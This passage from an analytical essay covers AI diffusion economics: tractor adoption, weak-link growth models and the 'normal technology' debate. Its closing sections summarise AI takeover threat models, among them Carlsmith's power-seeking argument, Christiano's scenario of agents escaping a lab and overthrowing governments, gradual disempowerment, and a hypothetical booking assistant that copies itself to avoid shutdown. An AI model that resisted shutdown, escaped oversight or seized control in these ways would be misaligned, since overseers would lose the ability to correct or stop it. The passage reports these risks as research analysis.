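The farm tractor fits the capability view better. The first commercially successful model, the Fordson of 1917, was cheap and nimble but too low to pass over growing corn, and its wheels were a fixed distance apart. *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* (Gross, 2017) cites a 1922 study that found such tractors could do 77% of the field operations for common grains but only 38% of those for crops grown in rows. A corn farmer with a tractor still needed four to six horses for the rest of the work, and five or six horses could do all the work on the farm, so the tractor would have replaced hardly any of them.

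International Harvester solved the problem in 1925 with the Farmall, which stood higher and had adjustable wheels. Gross compared about 1,000 Midwestern counties to see whether adoption followed what tractors could do. Between 1925 and 1930, the share of farms with a tractor rose by 0.4 percentage points more for each additional percentage point of farmland planted with wheat, while the amount of corn made no difference. In the 1930s the pattern reversed, and the corn counties caught up.

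Gross checks many other possible causes of this sequence, including farm size, wages, mortgage debt and government relief. Scarce credit, which had been a popular explanation, does not seem to explain it. Farmers in the Dakotas were among the first to buy tractors despite foreclosure rates near 50%, and about 80% of Midwestern farms had a car by 1930, when only a quarter had a tractor. The 1940 census, which recorded the age of the machines, shows that farms in wheat counties tended to own tractors from before 1930, while those in corn counties tended to own models from after 1935, as one would expect if corn farmers had waited for a suitable machine.

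Gross's result also changes how to interpret Manuelli and Seshadri's work on tractors and wages, which tracked average tractor quality over time. Gross objects that quality varied at least as much between places, because the same Fordson that was useful on a wheat farm was nearly useless on a corn farm. An average can therefore hide the moment when a technology becomes able to do a new kind of work.

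Gross separates a technology's range of uses, which depends on what it can do, from the number of users within that range, which depends on many other factors. The tractor's design had largely settled by the early 1940s, yet the share of Midwestern farms with one rose from 44% to 71% over that decade, probably because the war had drawn workers off the land. In the South, fewer than 5% of farms had a tractor in 1940, and researchers attribute this partly to labour arrangements such as sharecropping that discouraged labour-saving machines. Decisions also affected whether the Farmall was built at all. International Harvester's executives voted to stop funding the project in 1921, and only special funds from the company's president saved it.

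A technology can also remain only partly useful for a long time. In *The Diffusion of the Tractor in American Agriculture*, Olmstead finds that many farms used horses and tractors side by side for years, largely because early tractors had technical limits. A count of tractor owners would not have shown how much work horses still did.

Gross's method suggests a way to tell the two views apart for AI. If missing abilities hold AI back, its use should vary with the kind of work, as use varied with the crop in Gross's study, and should be similar across organisations that do the same work. Large differences between organisations that do the same work and have the same system would point to deployment decisions.

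### The boldest adopters and the most cautious

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, answered the essay in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The response argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most conservative adopters, when the most aggressive ones will set the pace. A hospital that wanted a sepsis tool had to hold meetings, pay the supplier, connect the software and train its doctors, whereas a doctor who wants a chatbot's opinion of a treatment plan can just type the plan in. The response cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without going through their institutions.

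Narayanan and Kapoor cite a very different figure from an American Medical Association survey, in which about 12% of doctors in 2024 said they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up one percentage point from the year before. The two results may not conflict, because "clinical decisions" covers more than second opinions, and neither measures how often the doctors used AI this way. Narayanan and Kapoor think second opinions are a sensible use, because even unreliable AI can help people find errors. They also distinguish releasing a capability to millions of people from diffusion, which depends on how long people use it and for what.

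A general-purpose chatbot removes much of the work of getting started, and a doctor can consult one privately, which helps explain why AI advice spread among doctors without a decision by any hospital. Delegation can't spread in the same way, because only a hospital can let a system order drugs by itself, and it would then have to consider malpractice claims and the rules for medical devices.

The AI Futures Project's forecast also requires less diffusion than the argument about hospitals suggests. The most important adopters in its scenario are AI developers, the government and the military. Slow adoption by hospitals would do little to prevent the rapid progress the project expects inside AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, so their essay does not address that part of the scenario.

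### Whether AI can speed up its own adoption

Firms had to redesign their factories for electricity, but AI might adapt itself to the job. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* raises this as a likely counter-argument, and Patel's case for AI as a drop-in worker rests on it. The AI Futures Project applies it to self-driving cars, arguing that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, so the fact that self-driving cars took two decades may show only that current AI learns inefficiently.

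This is a strong reply about learning, but a car must also be shown to be safe. If the acceptable rate is one serious accident per million miles, a fleet has to drive about three million miles without one before its owner can be 95% confident that the true rate is lower. The distance is the same whether the software learned to drive in twenty hours or twenty years. A thousand cars could cover it in 3,000 miles each, so the test need not take long. Better learning shortens development, but a regulator must still allow a thousand unproven cars on the road before that test can begin.

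The AI Futures Project expects very capable AI to help cut red tape too, by influencing bureaucracies. It cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that better technical design cannot overcome bottlenecks outside the system. That seems too strong if it means AI could not help at all. AI could draft a new rule or find evidence for one, though people who disagree about how much risk to accept would still have to settle that themselves.

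Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, still think the speed of human and organisational change limits AI's effects more than progress in capability does, and they announce a research organisation, STABL, to study such bottlenecks. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery while clinical trials go on taking years. They ask whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing and how regulators might change. On this view, people can change these limits, and the 2025 forecast that AI will take decades to spread depends partly on whether they do.

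### New firms in place of slow ones

If established firms are slow to reorganise, firms built around AI from the start might take their customers. Citadel Securities, a trading company, argued in early 2026 that a technology's ability to improve itself does not make its adoption self-reinforcing. Offsetting Behaviour's *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) counters that new firms can drive out old ones, a process named after the economist Joseph Schumpeter. The average firm might never learn to use AI well, but AI would still spread as the firms that failed to learn closed. Second Thoughts gives Uber, which disregarded taxi laws, as a precedent.

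The essay's best evidence for a reply is its history of self-driving cars. Waymo expanded cautiously and became the leader. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was set to shut down in 2025. Uber was notoriously lax about safety and had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think Waymo won because it was safer. But they compare only four companies, including Tesla, and Cruise fell behind partly because regulators acted. The reply is weaker for work such as translation, where a bad result rarely hurts anyone.

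Established firms' past investments are another obstacle. In the factory example, a newcomer with an electric factory had to recover its full cost of $110,000 a year, while the owner of the steam factory had already paid for the building and could stay in business as long as sales covered $100,000. The newcomer could serve new customers but could not undercut the old firm until its full cost fell below $100,000. A new AI-run accounting firm would likewise have to pay to win the clients and trust that an established firm already has. It would need a large cost advantage to displace established firms quickly, and the size of that advantage depends on how much of the work AI can do.

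### Whether general systems still need products

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that more general methods reduce the work of building some products, such as translation apps, which language models have made almost trivial to develop. But they argue that product development will still be needed. The systems that recommend posts on social media use increasingly general models, yet still require on the order of a million lines of other code for business rules, displays and other functions. Narayanan and Kapoor also see AI companies moving towards product development. OpenAI now sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to adapt its models to particular tasks, including advising farmers on pesticides.

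theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, sees no task that must remain out of reach. Developers can pay people to record themselves doing any job and add the recordings to the next round of training. That might well work, but it is a form of product development, since somebody has to choose the job, hire people who do it well and check the results. How long it takes to cover the economy depends on how much training on one job, such as bookkeeping, helps with another, such as insurance claims, which is also where Patel and Reed disagree.

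### What would follow from much stronger AI

Narayanan and Kapoor agree with their critics more than either side expected. They wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) with Kokotajlo and two of his *AI 2027* co-authors. The paper defines strong AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as the best people, and can do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply. Both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology until something like this exists, and that industries will meanwhile hand over tasks gradually, as they become convinced that the systems are reliable and build the workflows for them.

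Both sides therefore predict slow diffusion for now, so the slow pace so far favours neither. They can still disagree about the cause. An industry that waits for proof of reliability may be waiting because the systems are unreliable, and better models would then speed up adoption.

Narayanan and Kapoor also agree that things "would not be normal at all" if strong AGI were developed and deployed within the next decade. When earlier technology automated a task, workers moved to others, but strong AGI would by definition be better than workers at moving to new tasks too. This is a substantial concession, but it applies only if strong AGI is deployed as well as developed, and they do not believe that anyone can develop it in a laboratory. They think a system can reach that level only through feedback from real use, which limits the pace. *AI 2027* forecast that AI would automate AI research first,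 and its authors' median dates for strong AGI ranged from 2030 to 2035.

theahura argues that the whole debate comes down to whether AI will acquire the full range of human abilities. The joint article supports much of this, since both sides say the normal technology view would fail if strong AGI spread within a decade. But an AI with every human ability could still wait for a licence or a change in the law, and those delays would decide how soon any sector felt its effects.

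The two sides also thought AI might match or beat experts on nearly all existing tests by 2027 or 2028 and still sometimes fail to book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. The Asterisk article explains both predictions by noting that a system can do well on average and badly in rare cases. They also expected that AI in early 2029 would not be able to discover new science by itself. An OpenAI model's solution of a Millennium Prize problem, which Patel cites as a reason for changing his mind, is early evidence against that forecast. The evidence is limited because people had posed the problem and mathematics needs no experiments.

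Narayanan and Kapoor have qualified their thesis over time. Their original essay held that it applied no matter how fast AI methods improved. By September 2025 they acknowledged that the whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI came to improve itself. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote, Narayanan (2026) defends the thesis as correct "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, again giving self-improving AI as the example. Narayanan still holds that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. This version is easier to defend, but it drops the claim that the speed of AI research doesn't matter. If self-improvement could end the period in which AI behaves normally, then how long diffusion stays slow depends partly on how soon self-improvement arrives.

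Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan want to measure progress towards self-improving AI. They think most existing tests use tasks with easily checked answers, where models have advanced fastest. In their first evaluation, they asked leading agents to carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the evaluation regularly with better models to get early warning if the results change.

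## The view that the least automated tasks set the pace

Patel blames the slow spread of AI on the abilities it still lacks, while Narayanan and Kapoor blame slow organisations. Some growth economists think both matter because most work consists of tasks that depend on one another, so the tasks left to people limit what a firm gains from automating the rest. A weak link is a task that AI does not do well and that limits the output of the whole process. A task that AI could do well, but that a manager or a law reserves for people, limits output in the same way.

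Computers are the standard example. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes the Stanford economist Charles Jones, who points out that an ordinary desk now holds about 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s. The person at the desk is nowhere near 100 million times as productive, and the US economy kept growing at about 2% a year.

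### From half the tasks to nearly all of them

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), put this idea into a formula. If x is the output of each task, then total output, leaving aside general technical progress, is

Y = [average of x^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If it is below one, every task is essential, and even unlimited output of one cannot replace another. At an elasticity of 0.5 the formula becomes much simpler:

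Y = 1 / (average of 1/x)

Here a task's scarcity is 1/x, where x is its output, and total output is one divided by the average scarcity. Suppose there are ten equal tasks, each with an output of 1, so that total output is also 1. If AI makes five of them free and instant, their scarcity falls to zero, the average falls to 0.5 and total output doubles. The people who did those five tasks can then move to the other five and double the output of each. That halves the average scarcity to 0.25 and raises total output to four times its original level. If AI takes over nine of the ten tasks, total output rises tenfold, and it reaches a hundred times its original level once everyone has moved to the last task.

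The difference between 10 and 100 depends on whether people can retrain, move house or get a licence for the work that remains, not on what AI can do.

When AI does a share b of the tasks and workers can move, output is 1/(1 − b)². (For other elasticities σ, the exponent is 1/(1 − σ) instead of 2.) Suppose AI takes over one percentage point of all tasks each year. Output grows by 2% in the first year, 4% in the 51st and 23% in the 91st, and it quadruples in the 99th. Although the pace of automation never changes, an observer in the 20th year might call AI an ordinary technology, and one in the 99th might think it had just crossed a capability threshold.

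The late rise depends on AI keeping up that pace to the end, which it may not do if the last tasks are the hardest. If AI instead takes over 5% of the remaining tasks each year, output grows at a steady 11%. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models automation that depends on data and finds that it always becomes slow in the long run, even when AI eventually does everything. Growth in the model still explodes because capital keeps accumulating, but long-run wages stagnate.

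Automated tasks still require machines. In the model of Aghion and colleagues, each newly automated task spreads the same stock of machines more thinly. As machines accumulate, their products become cheap and take up a smaller share of spending, while the remaining human work takes up a larger one. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. In one simulation of the model, workers end up doing a vanishing share of the tasks but still earn about two-thirds of all income.

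### What past automation implies

How slowly the gains arrive depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which nobody observes directly. Jones and Tonetti (2026) set it at 0.3 in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* Most estimates of how easily capital replaces labour lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and they argue that these are upper limits for substitution between tasks, since firms can also replace labour by moving whole tasks to machines. They also argue that if computing could easily replace other inputs, its share of income should have grown as chips improved. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of income paid for computers in American business has fallen from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%.

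Jones and Tonetti then ask what would have happened if machines had improved as they did after 1950 but had never taken on new tasks. They find that at least 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. Better machines helped mainly because firms kept finding more tasks for them.

This estimate relies on a doubtful measurement. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to research the history of each industry and determine which tasks machines had taken over and when, a step they call "heroic". If automation went only half as fast as ChatGPT's estimates suggest, the minimum amount by which machines' annual productivity growth exceeds workers' falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1.

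Software makes up about 2% of the US economy. They calculate that if AI did all of that work with infinite productivity, output would rise by about 2% at an elasticity of 0.5, and by less than 1% at 0.3. Doing the same for all cognitive tasks, which they put at a third of the economy, would raise output by 18%. But that figure assumes that the displaced workers do nothing afterwards. If those workers all moved to the remaining human tasks and doubled the labour there, the same formula would give a gain of nearly 50%.

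For their forecast, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model, so that automation produces ideas and ideas lead to more automation. In one version, machines keep improving relative to workers at the rate typical of American business since 1950. Annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be with constant growth. In the other version, machines in every industry improve as fast as they do in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always require people. Because infinite income is impossible, the model is unreliable near that date.

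In the slower version, growth looks the same for about 75 years whether AI eventually does every task or leaves 3% to people. If the model is right, growth statistics from the next few decades will not show whether any task is permanently beyond AI.

### Why the remaining work matters more

Within a firm, one poorly done task can spoil the whole result, not just limit how much gets done. Economists call this the O-ring theory, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models output by multiplying together the quality of every task. In the model, a worker who hands one task to a machine can spend more time on the others.

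Suppose the dental receptionist splits the day equally between answering the phone and helping patients at the desk, and does each job half as well as someone who did only that job. Overall quality is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If an AI assistant takes over the phone and does that job at 0.4, the receptionist can spend the whole day on patients and reach 1. Overall quality then rises to 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, even though the AI handles the phone slightly worse than the receptionist did.

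Mistakes at the desk also do more damage. If the receptionist does that job 10% worse, the practice now loses 0.04 of quality instead of 0.025. This is why Gans and Goldfarb find that partial automation can raise workers' pay. They also conclude that forecasts that add up the tasks AI could do will overstate how many people lose their jobs.

If the same AI also took over the desk at a quality of 0.4, overall quality would fall to 0.16, because the AI would be replacing a receptionist who can now concentrate. The practice would keep the receptionist unless saving the wage was worth more than the lost quality. As with the chains of steps that Demirer and colleagues describe, firms may therefore hand over several tasks at once after a long pause. Such a pause does not prove that the models have stopped improving or that managers are timid.

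### Fitting a general model to a particular use

Even when AI can do a task, setting it up may cost too much for a single firm. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* gives the example of a small bakery with five bakers, each of whom costs $48,000 a year. Checking the quality of ingredients takes about 6% of their time, so a camera system that did all of it would save about $14,000 a year, far less than the system would cost. An industrial bakery with hundreds of bakers could spread the same cost over much more work.

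The researchers applied this reasoning to 414 tasks that computer vision could take over. At 2022 wages, firms could profitably have automated tasks that accounted for only 23% of the pay for such work. Even a firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its own work of this kind. But if suppliers sold each system to a whole industry at competitive prices, the share would rise to as much as 88%. The technology is the same in both cases, so the way suppliers sell AI can matter as much as a large improvement in the technology.

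These estimates are now mainly of historical interest because they concern systems trained for one visual task. A bakery can now give a general model a photograph and a description of good flour. That probably removes much of the training cost, though someone must still install the camera, test the results and connect the system to the bakery's orders.

### Computing power and investment

Even when AI can do a task well and cheaply, it needs chips to run on. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates the world economy with this requirement at its center. Its basic quantity is effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Developers use some of it to train models, and more training lets AI do a larger share of tasks. The rest runs the trained models and determines how many "digital workers" are available. A shortage of chips could therefore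 limit how much AI is used for work it already does well.

The simulated economy invests part of its output in chips, data centres and research, which increase automation and so produce more output to invest. Building capacity quickly costs more than building it slowly. Users can also set the simulation so that investors are uncertain about what AI will achieve, or so that displaced workers cannot move to other tasks.

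GATE includes weak links too, but its growth rates are far higher than those of Jones and Tonetti. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth may exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. Even if investors are uncertain, workers are immobile and developers capture only part of the benefits of their research, growth is still 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks.

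Much of the gap comes from the speed of automation. At GATE's default elasticity of about 0.6, the formula from the worked example gives a 2.5-fold rise in output when AI takes over 30% of tasks and workers move to the remaining tasks. That is growth of 20% a year if the change takes five years, but 3% a year if it takes thirty. At Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3, growth over the five years would still be about 11% a year. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the disagreement largely to the weight economists give to weak links, but this arithmetic suggests that speed matters at least as much. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) treats speed as the main issue, and predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040 because it expects automation to come earlier than Jones assumes.

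GATE can't show that automation will be that fast. In its default simulation, the world invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025 and its economy grows by 23% in 2027, a rate Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. Epoch AI stresses that the results follow from the model's assumptions and are not its own forecasts. One assumption is that, with enough effective compute, AI can do any task without extra equipment such as robots.

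The simulation also includes little about deployment. Its frictions mostly affect investors, builders and displaced workers, and it leaves out customers who have access to AI but don't use it. The technical paper, also called *GATE* (2025), lists rules that protect the work of lawyers and judges as something to add later. So GATE shows that weak links alone need not keep growth low if AI takes over tasks quickly, but it doesn't test whether organisations would let that happen.

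Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that the current trends in chips, energy and investment behind the growth in computing power could continue until 2030. It lists shortages of chips or energy, nervous investors and strict regulation among the most likely causes of a slowdown, so on this view decisions about AI could also limit capability.

### Fast, but not instant

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, took a position between the two camps in a February 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He described two fast exponential curves, one for model capability and a later one for the models' spread through the economy. He said AI would spread much faster than any earlier technology, "but not infinitely fast".

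Amodei's example was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A developer can start using it almost immediately, and the work is much the same at a startup and at a large food company. Yet the large company adopts it many months later, because its lawyers must approve it, somebody must set up accounts and security permissions, and old software may need rewriting. Since the tool is the same and the task is roughly the same, this is reasonable evidence that organisations cause some delay. But the delay is months, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades, and the example concerns a product that individual programmers can easily try.

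Amodei cited Anthropic's revenue as evidence that AI is spreading fast. It grew from $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and $9–10 billion in 2025. One supplier's revenue doesn't show how much of the growth came from better models and how much from wider use, and Amodei has an obvious interest in describing the spread as fast.

Patel objected that programmers were starting many projects with such tools without a visible surge in new software. Amodei agreed that writing 90% of the lines of code is a weak criterion, which models had already met at Anthropic. Doing 90% of a software engineer's tasks from start to finish is much harder, and doing all of them is harder still. This fits the weak-link account well, because if AI writes the code while people still decide what to build and check that it works, those human tasks limit how much software reaches users.

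### Whether firms can design weak links away

The formula takes the list of tasks as given, but firms can rearrange their work so that a weak task matters less. Demirer and colleagues show that when a chain of AI steps has a single check at the end, a firm can benefit from giving AI even a step that people do better. Suppose AI does the first and third steps of a job perfectly, the middle step takes a person 15 minutes, and each check of AI's work takes a person 10 minutes. If a person does the middle step, the job takes 35 minutes of human time, including two checks. If AI does all three steps, the job needs only one 10-minute check, unless the result is wrong and AI has to start again.

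Considered alone, the middle step is worth giving to AI only if AI succeeds more than 67% of the time, since otherwise repeated checks take longer than doing the 15 minutes of work by hand. As part of the chain, it is worth giving to AI at any success rate above 29%. AI is still weak at the step, but handing it back to a person would take more time than AI's failures do.

Demirer and colleagues find signs of this in practice. When similar steps occur in different workflows, AI is more likely to do them where it also does the neighbouring steps. It also does less of the work when the steps that suit it are scattered among steps that don't. A language model ordered the tasks in their data on occupations, but the pattern also appears in business processes that practitioners ordered themselves. In the example, though, a failure requires only another check. If a failed attempt could injure a patient,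 a chain that succeeds 29% of the time would be unacceptable.

Redesigning work requires coordination, meaning decisions about who does what and in which order, which Bontadini and colleagues treat as a task in itself. Their preliminary estimates are consistent with an economy that has weak links and has invested too little in reorganising. However, a few AI developers dominate the data, so the estimates may not describe ordinary firms. AI may also become able to coordinate, in which case better models would help remove the weak links that slow their own use.

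### A signature the law requires

Redesign helps little when the law requires a person to do a task. Suppose a contract takes a lawyer ten hours, and the law requires the lawyer to spend the last half-hour reviewing it personally. If AI does everything else, the lawyer can finish 20 contracts in the time that one used to take. A better model can't raise that number while the rule stands.

The limit is less rigid if the rule requires the lawyer to understand the contract but sets no minimum time. A good AI summary might cut the review to ten minutes and raise the number of contracts to 60. If the rule requires only a signature, which takes 30 seconds, the number rises to 1,200, but the rule then does little to slow the work or protect the client. AI capability therefore cannot remove the weak link that a sign-off rule creates, but it may affect how much the rule slows the work.

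Such a rule also keeps displaced workers from moving to the remaining task. A paralegal who used to draft contracts can't review them without qualifying as a lawyer, so the law firm gets the first gain in the worked example but not the second. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) finds that protecting a set of tasks can preserve the top job (in this example, the lawyer's) while eliminating the less expert job that used to include the automated task (the paralegal's).

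### Which tasks are indispensable

Jones and Tonetti list tasks that people will probably still do for decades: helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate deal and playing professional sport. These tasks stay human for different reasons. Automating the rewiring would require a robot with better hands, so better technology could remove that weak link. Professional sport stays human because spectators want to watch people, however well a machine could play.

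Some tasks look indispensable only because of how people do them now. A dental practice must agree on a time with each patient, but it doesn't need a phone call if patients book online. Jones and Tonetti allow for this by defining tasks broadly, as "till the soil" rather than "lead the ox", and counting each new method as another way to do the same task. The definition matters a great deal to the forecast, because defining tasks broadly may leave very few that no machine will ever do, instead of many.

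A task can also be essential to one product and irrelevant to another. If kindergarten teaching never becomes faster, it will take up a growing share of spending and hold down economic growth, but freight companies can still use AI for all their planning. Weak links therefore explain small gains better than they explain slow adoption. Computers, for example, are in nearly every office but account for only 3% of income. Weak links slow adoption only where a firm's other tasks limit the gain from automating one task so much that the system isn't worth its cost.

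The tasks AI can't yet do may delay its harms less than its benefits. The benefits may have to wait until AI can do nearly everything. But when every task is essential, damage to one can stop the rest, so a serious attack might require only one ability. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) warns that AI with superhuman ability in software engineering alone could let someone do great damage by hacking the financial system.

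## Whether unified control needs highly capable AI

Controlling a bank means deciding what it does, even when its directors object. An AI system with one superhuman ability might be able to bring down a bank's computers, as Jones warns, but that would not put it in charge of the bank. To gain control, a system needs enough ability to overcome anyone who resists, though it may need much less if people willingly hand decisions over. If they keep the power to take those decisions back, even a very capable system may never gain control.

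### Taking power from people who resist

Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, set out the case that AI might seize power. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divides the argument into six premises, each of which assumes the ones before it:

1. By 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand power.
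2. There will be strong incentives to build and use them.
3. It will be much harder to build such systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do so but still seem attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems in use will seek power and do great damage, for instance more than $1 trillion's worth.
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

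Carlsmith put the chance of such a catastrophe at about 5% in 2021 and at more than 10% a year later. Multiplying the probabilities of premises like these gives a low figure even when each premise is fairly likely. For example, if six premises each have a 60% chance of being true, given the earlier ones, the chance that all six are true is also about 5%.

The first premise contains three conditions. Advanced capability means outperforming the best people at tasks that bring power today, such as science, engineering, military strategy or persuasion. Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans based on a model of the world. Strategic awareness means this model represents fairly accurately what the system would gain from power over people. Suppose a dental practice tells its booking assistant to keep the calendar full. Without strategic awareness, the assistant might plan well and still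 do nothing when the manager tries to switch it off. With strategic awareness, it could work out that it can't fill appointments once it is off, and that copying itself to another computer would help. Carlsmith contrasts such a system with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

The system has to be superior at only some of these tasks, so it could meet the condition and still be unable to do most jobs. The ability to seize power is therefore different from the ability to serve as a drop-in worker.

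Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk of a takeover over the next year was nearer to 10% than to 1%. He also saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at almost everything, within a year if developers do not slow down. If the takeover risk is 10% and a takeover that soon would require superintelligence, then superintelligence would lead to a takeover at least three times in ten. Both figures are personal estimates, and there is no record of past cases to check them against.

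In Christiano's scenario, as summarised by Häggström (2026) in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, a swarm of AI agents inside an AI company gains effective control of the company and copies itself outside it. Billions of copies take over infrastructure that runs on the internet, then overthrow the US government. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Christiano as saying that his main short-term worry is the automation of AI research, which would supply the necessary ability. In this scenario, as in the AI Futures Project's forecast, slow diffusion outside the AI companies would offer little protection.

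Such a system might not have to overpower a government directly. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports a lecture in Toronto in which Christiano described how it could recruit human allies or turn people with conflicting goals against one another. If a government then tried to shut the system down, ordinary people might not know whether AI, the government or a technology company had caused the trouble.

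None of this shows that control always requires such ability. Carlsmith presents the argument as one worry among several. A system that seizes power needs high capability because people resist, and how much it needs depends on how well they can resist. When a system running a port ignores an order to stop, it has to prevent the staff from returning to manual operation if they could do so within an hour, but it doesn't have to do anything if nobody remembers how to run the port by hand.

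### Handing power over piece by piece

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control without any AI system planning to take it. Economies and governments serve people partly because people deliberately influence them, by voting and by choosing what to buy. The paper suggests that a more important reason may be that firms and states have always needed people's work.

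Competition starts the process by pushing companies to remove human oversight of AI. Suppose two freight companies each charge $100 for a delivery that costs them $95, including $8 for managers who check the AI's decisions. If one company dismisses those managers, its cost falls to $87 and it can cut its price to $94. If the other company matches that price, it loses a dollar on every delivery unless it dismisses its managers too.

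As AI replaces labour, people lose their main source of income. Labour has received about 60% of US national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Without wages, people can buy less, so their wishes have less effect on what firms produce. They also have less reason to learn skills that AI may soon take over, which makes the change harder to undo.

People then lose leverage over firms, because a strike hardly affects a company with few employees. Their leverage over the state also declines. Governments need citizens to pay taxes and to serve as officials, police and soldiers, all of whom can refuse an order. A government that taxes AI companies and uses automated police depends much less on its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and can act more independently of their people.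 Elections might continue but have less effect on what the government does.

A healthy institution may not be able to correct a failing one. If wages collapsed, the state could pay everyone an income from taxes on AI profits, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. Companies that profit from replacing people could also spend some of those profits on lobbying and advertising. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people's loss of influence could become "effectively irreversible".

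*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a similar process, which it calls the erosion of control, but focuses more on what people would lose by stopping it. Each decision to rely more on AI seems sensible at the time. Companies first use AI to write emails and later to run departments and supply chains. Once work moves at AI's speed, people need more AI to keep up. Eventually they can't switch the systems off without losing their livelihoods, much as they can't do without the electricity grid, and they no longer have the skills to take over. Governments keep automated defences because an army without them would be outmatched.

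### A web of automated companies

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), AI researcher Andrew Critch imagines how this could happen to a whole economy. Competing suppliers sell software that advises managers and soon replaces most of them. Companies that keep human managers fall behind. Largely automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities begin to trade with one another and with factories whose robots can build almost anything. Eventually this "production web" can run without anything from outside companies. Within a few years, most of its workers have left with generous retirement packages.

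Goods become very cheap, so nobody can show a court that consumers are worse off. Regulators struggle to follow what the companies are doing. In one version, countries with strict rules loosen them or fall behind countries that already have. Even the companies' boards can't tell whether the companies serve people or merely appease them. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, people rely on the companies too heavily to stop them. The companies then use up or destroy land, water and oxygen that people need and machines don't.

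Critch varies the details of the scenario to show that they matter little. Software might replace engineers before managers, or banks might automate instead of losing the companies' business to digital currencies, but the economy still ends up automated because competition favours whichever company automates next. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. The group keeps going if one person wanders off, and it makes little difference who is in front. Correcting one AI system or one company would therefore not be enough to change the outcome.

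### Broad competence in place of strategy

For most of the gradual process, no AI system has to outwit a government, but these accounts still assume capable AI. Kulveit and colleagues assume machines that can compete with people in almost every role in society. Whittlestone and Clarke (2022) likewise say in *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* that the worry about losing control assumes AI good enough to make automating most of the economy both possible and desirable. The systems Carlsmith describes could be superior at a few tasks that bring power, whereas the companies Critch describes need machines that can build houses, repair pipes and negotiate contracts. The gradual route therefore requires less strategic ability but a much broader range of skills.

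The range matters partly because of weak links. The people who do the last essential tasks are hard to replace and, as in the simulation by Aghion and colleagues, can still earn most of the income. If only human electricians could repair data centres, a strike by them could stop much of the economy. A simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues shows a similar pattern, in which wages rise at first and collapse only late in automation, though before it is complete. Some workers might therefore keep their leverage until AI can do nearly everything.

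Citizens could lose leverage over the state long before AI can do most of their jobs. Oil revenue can make a government less dependent on its citizens without replacing their labor. Taxes from a few automated industries could do the same, even while AI still couldn't do jobs such as running a kindergarten. The government would also need police who obeyed it, so it would have to automate enforcement or pay its officers well. The rulers would then control many sectors through AI, which counts as unified control by an owner even if every AI system obeyed.

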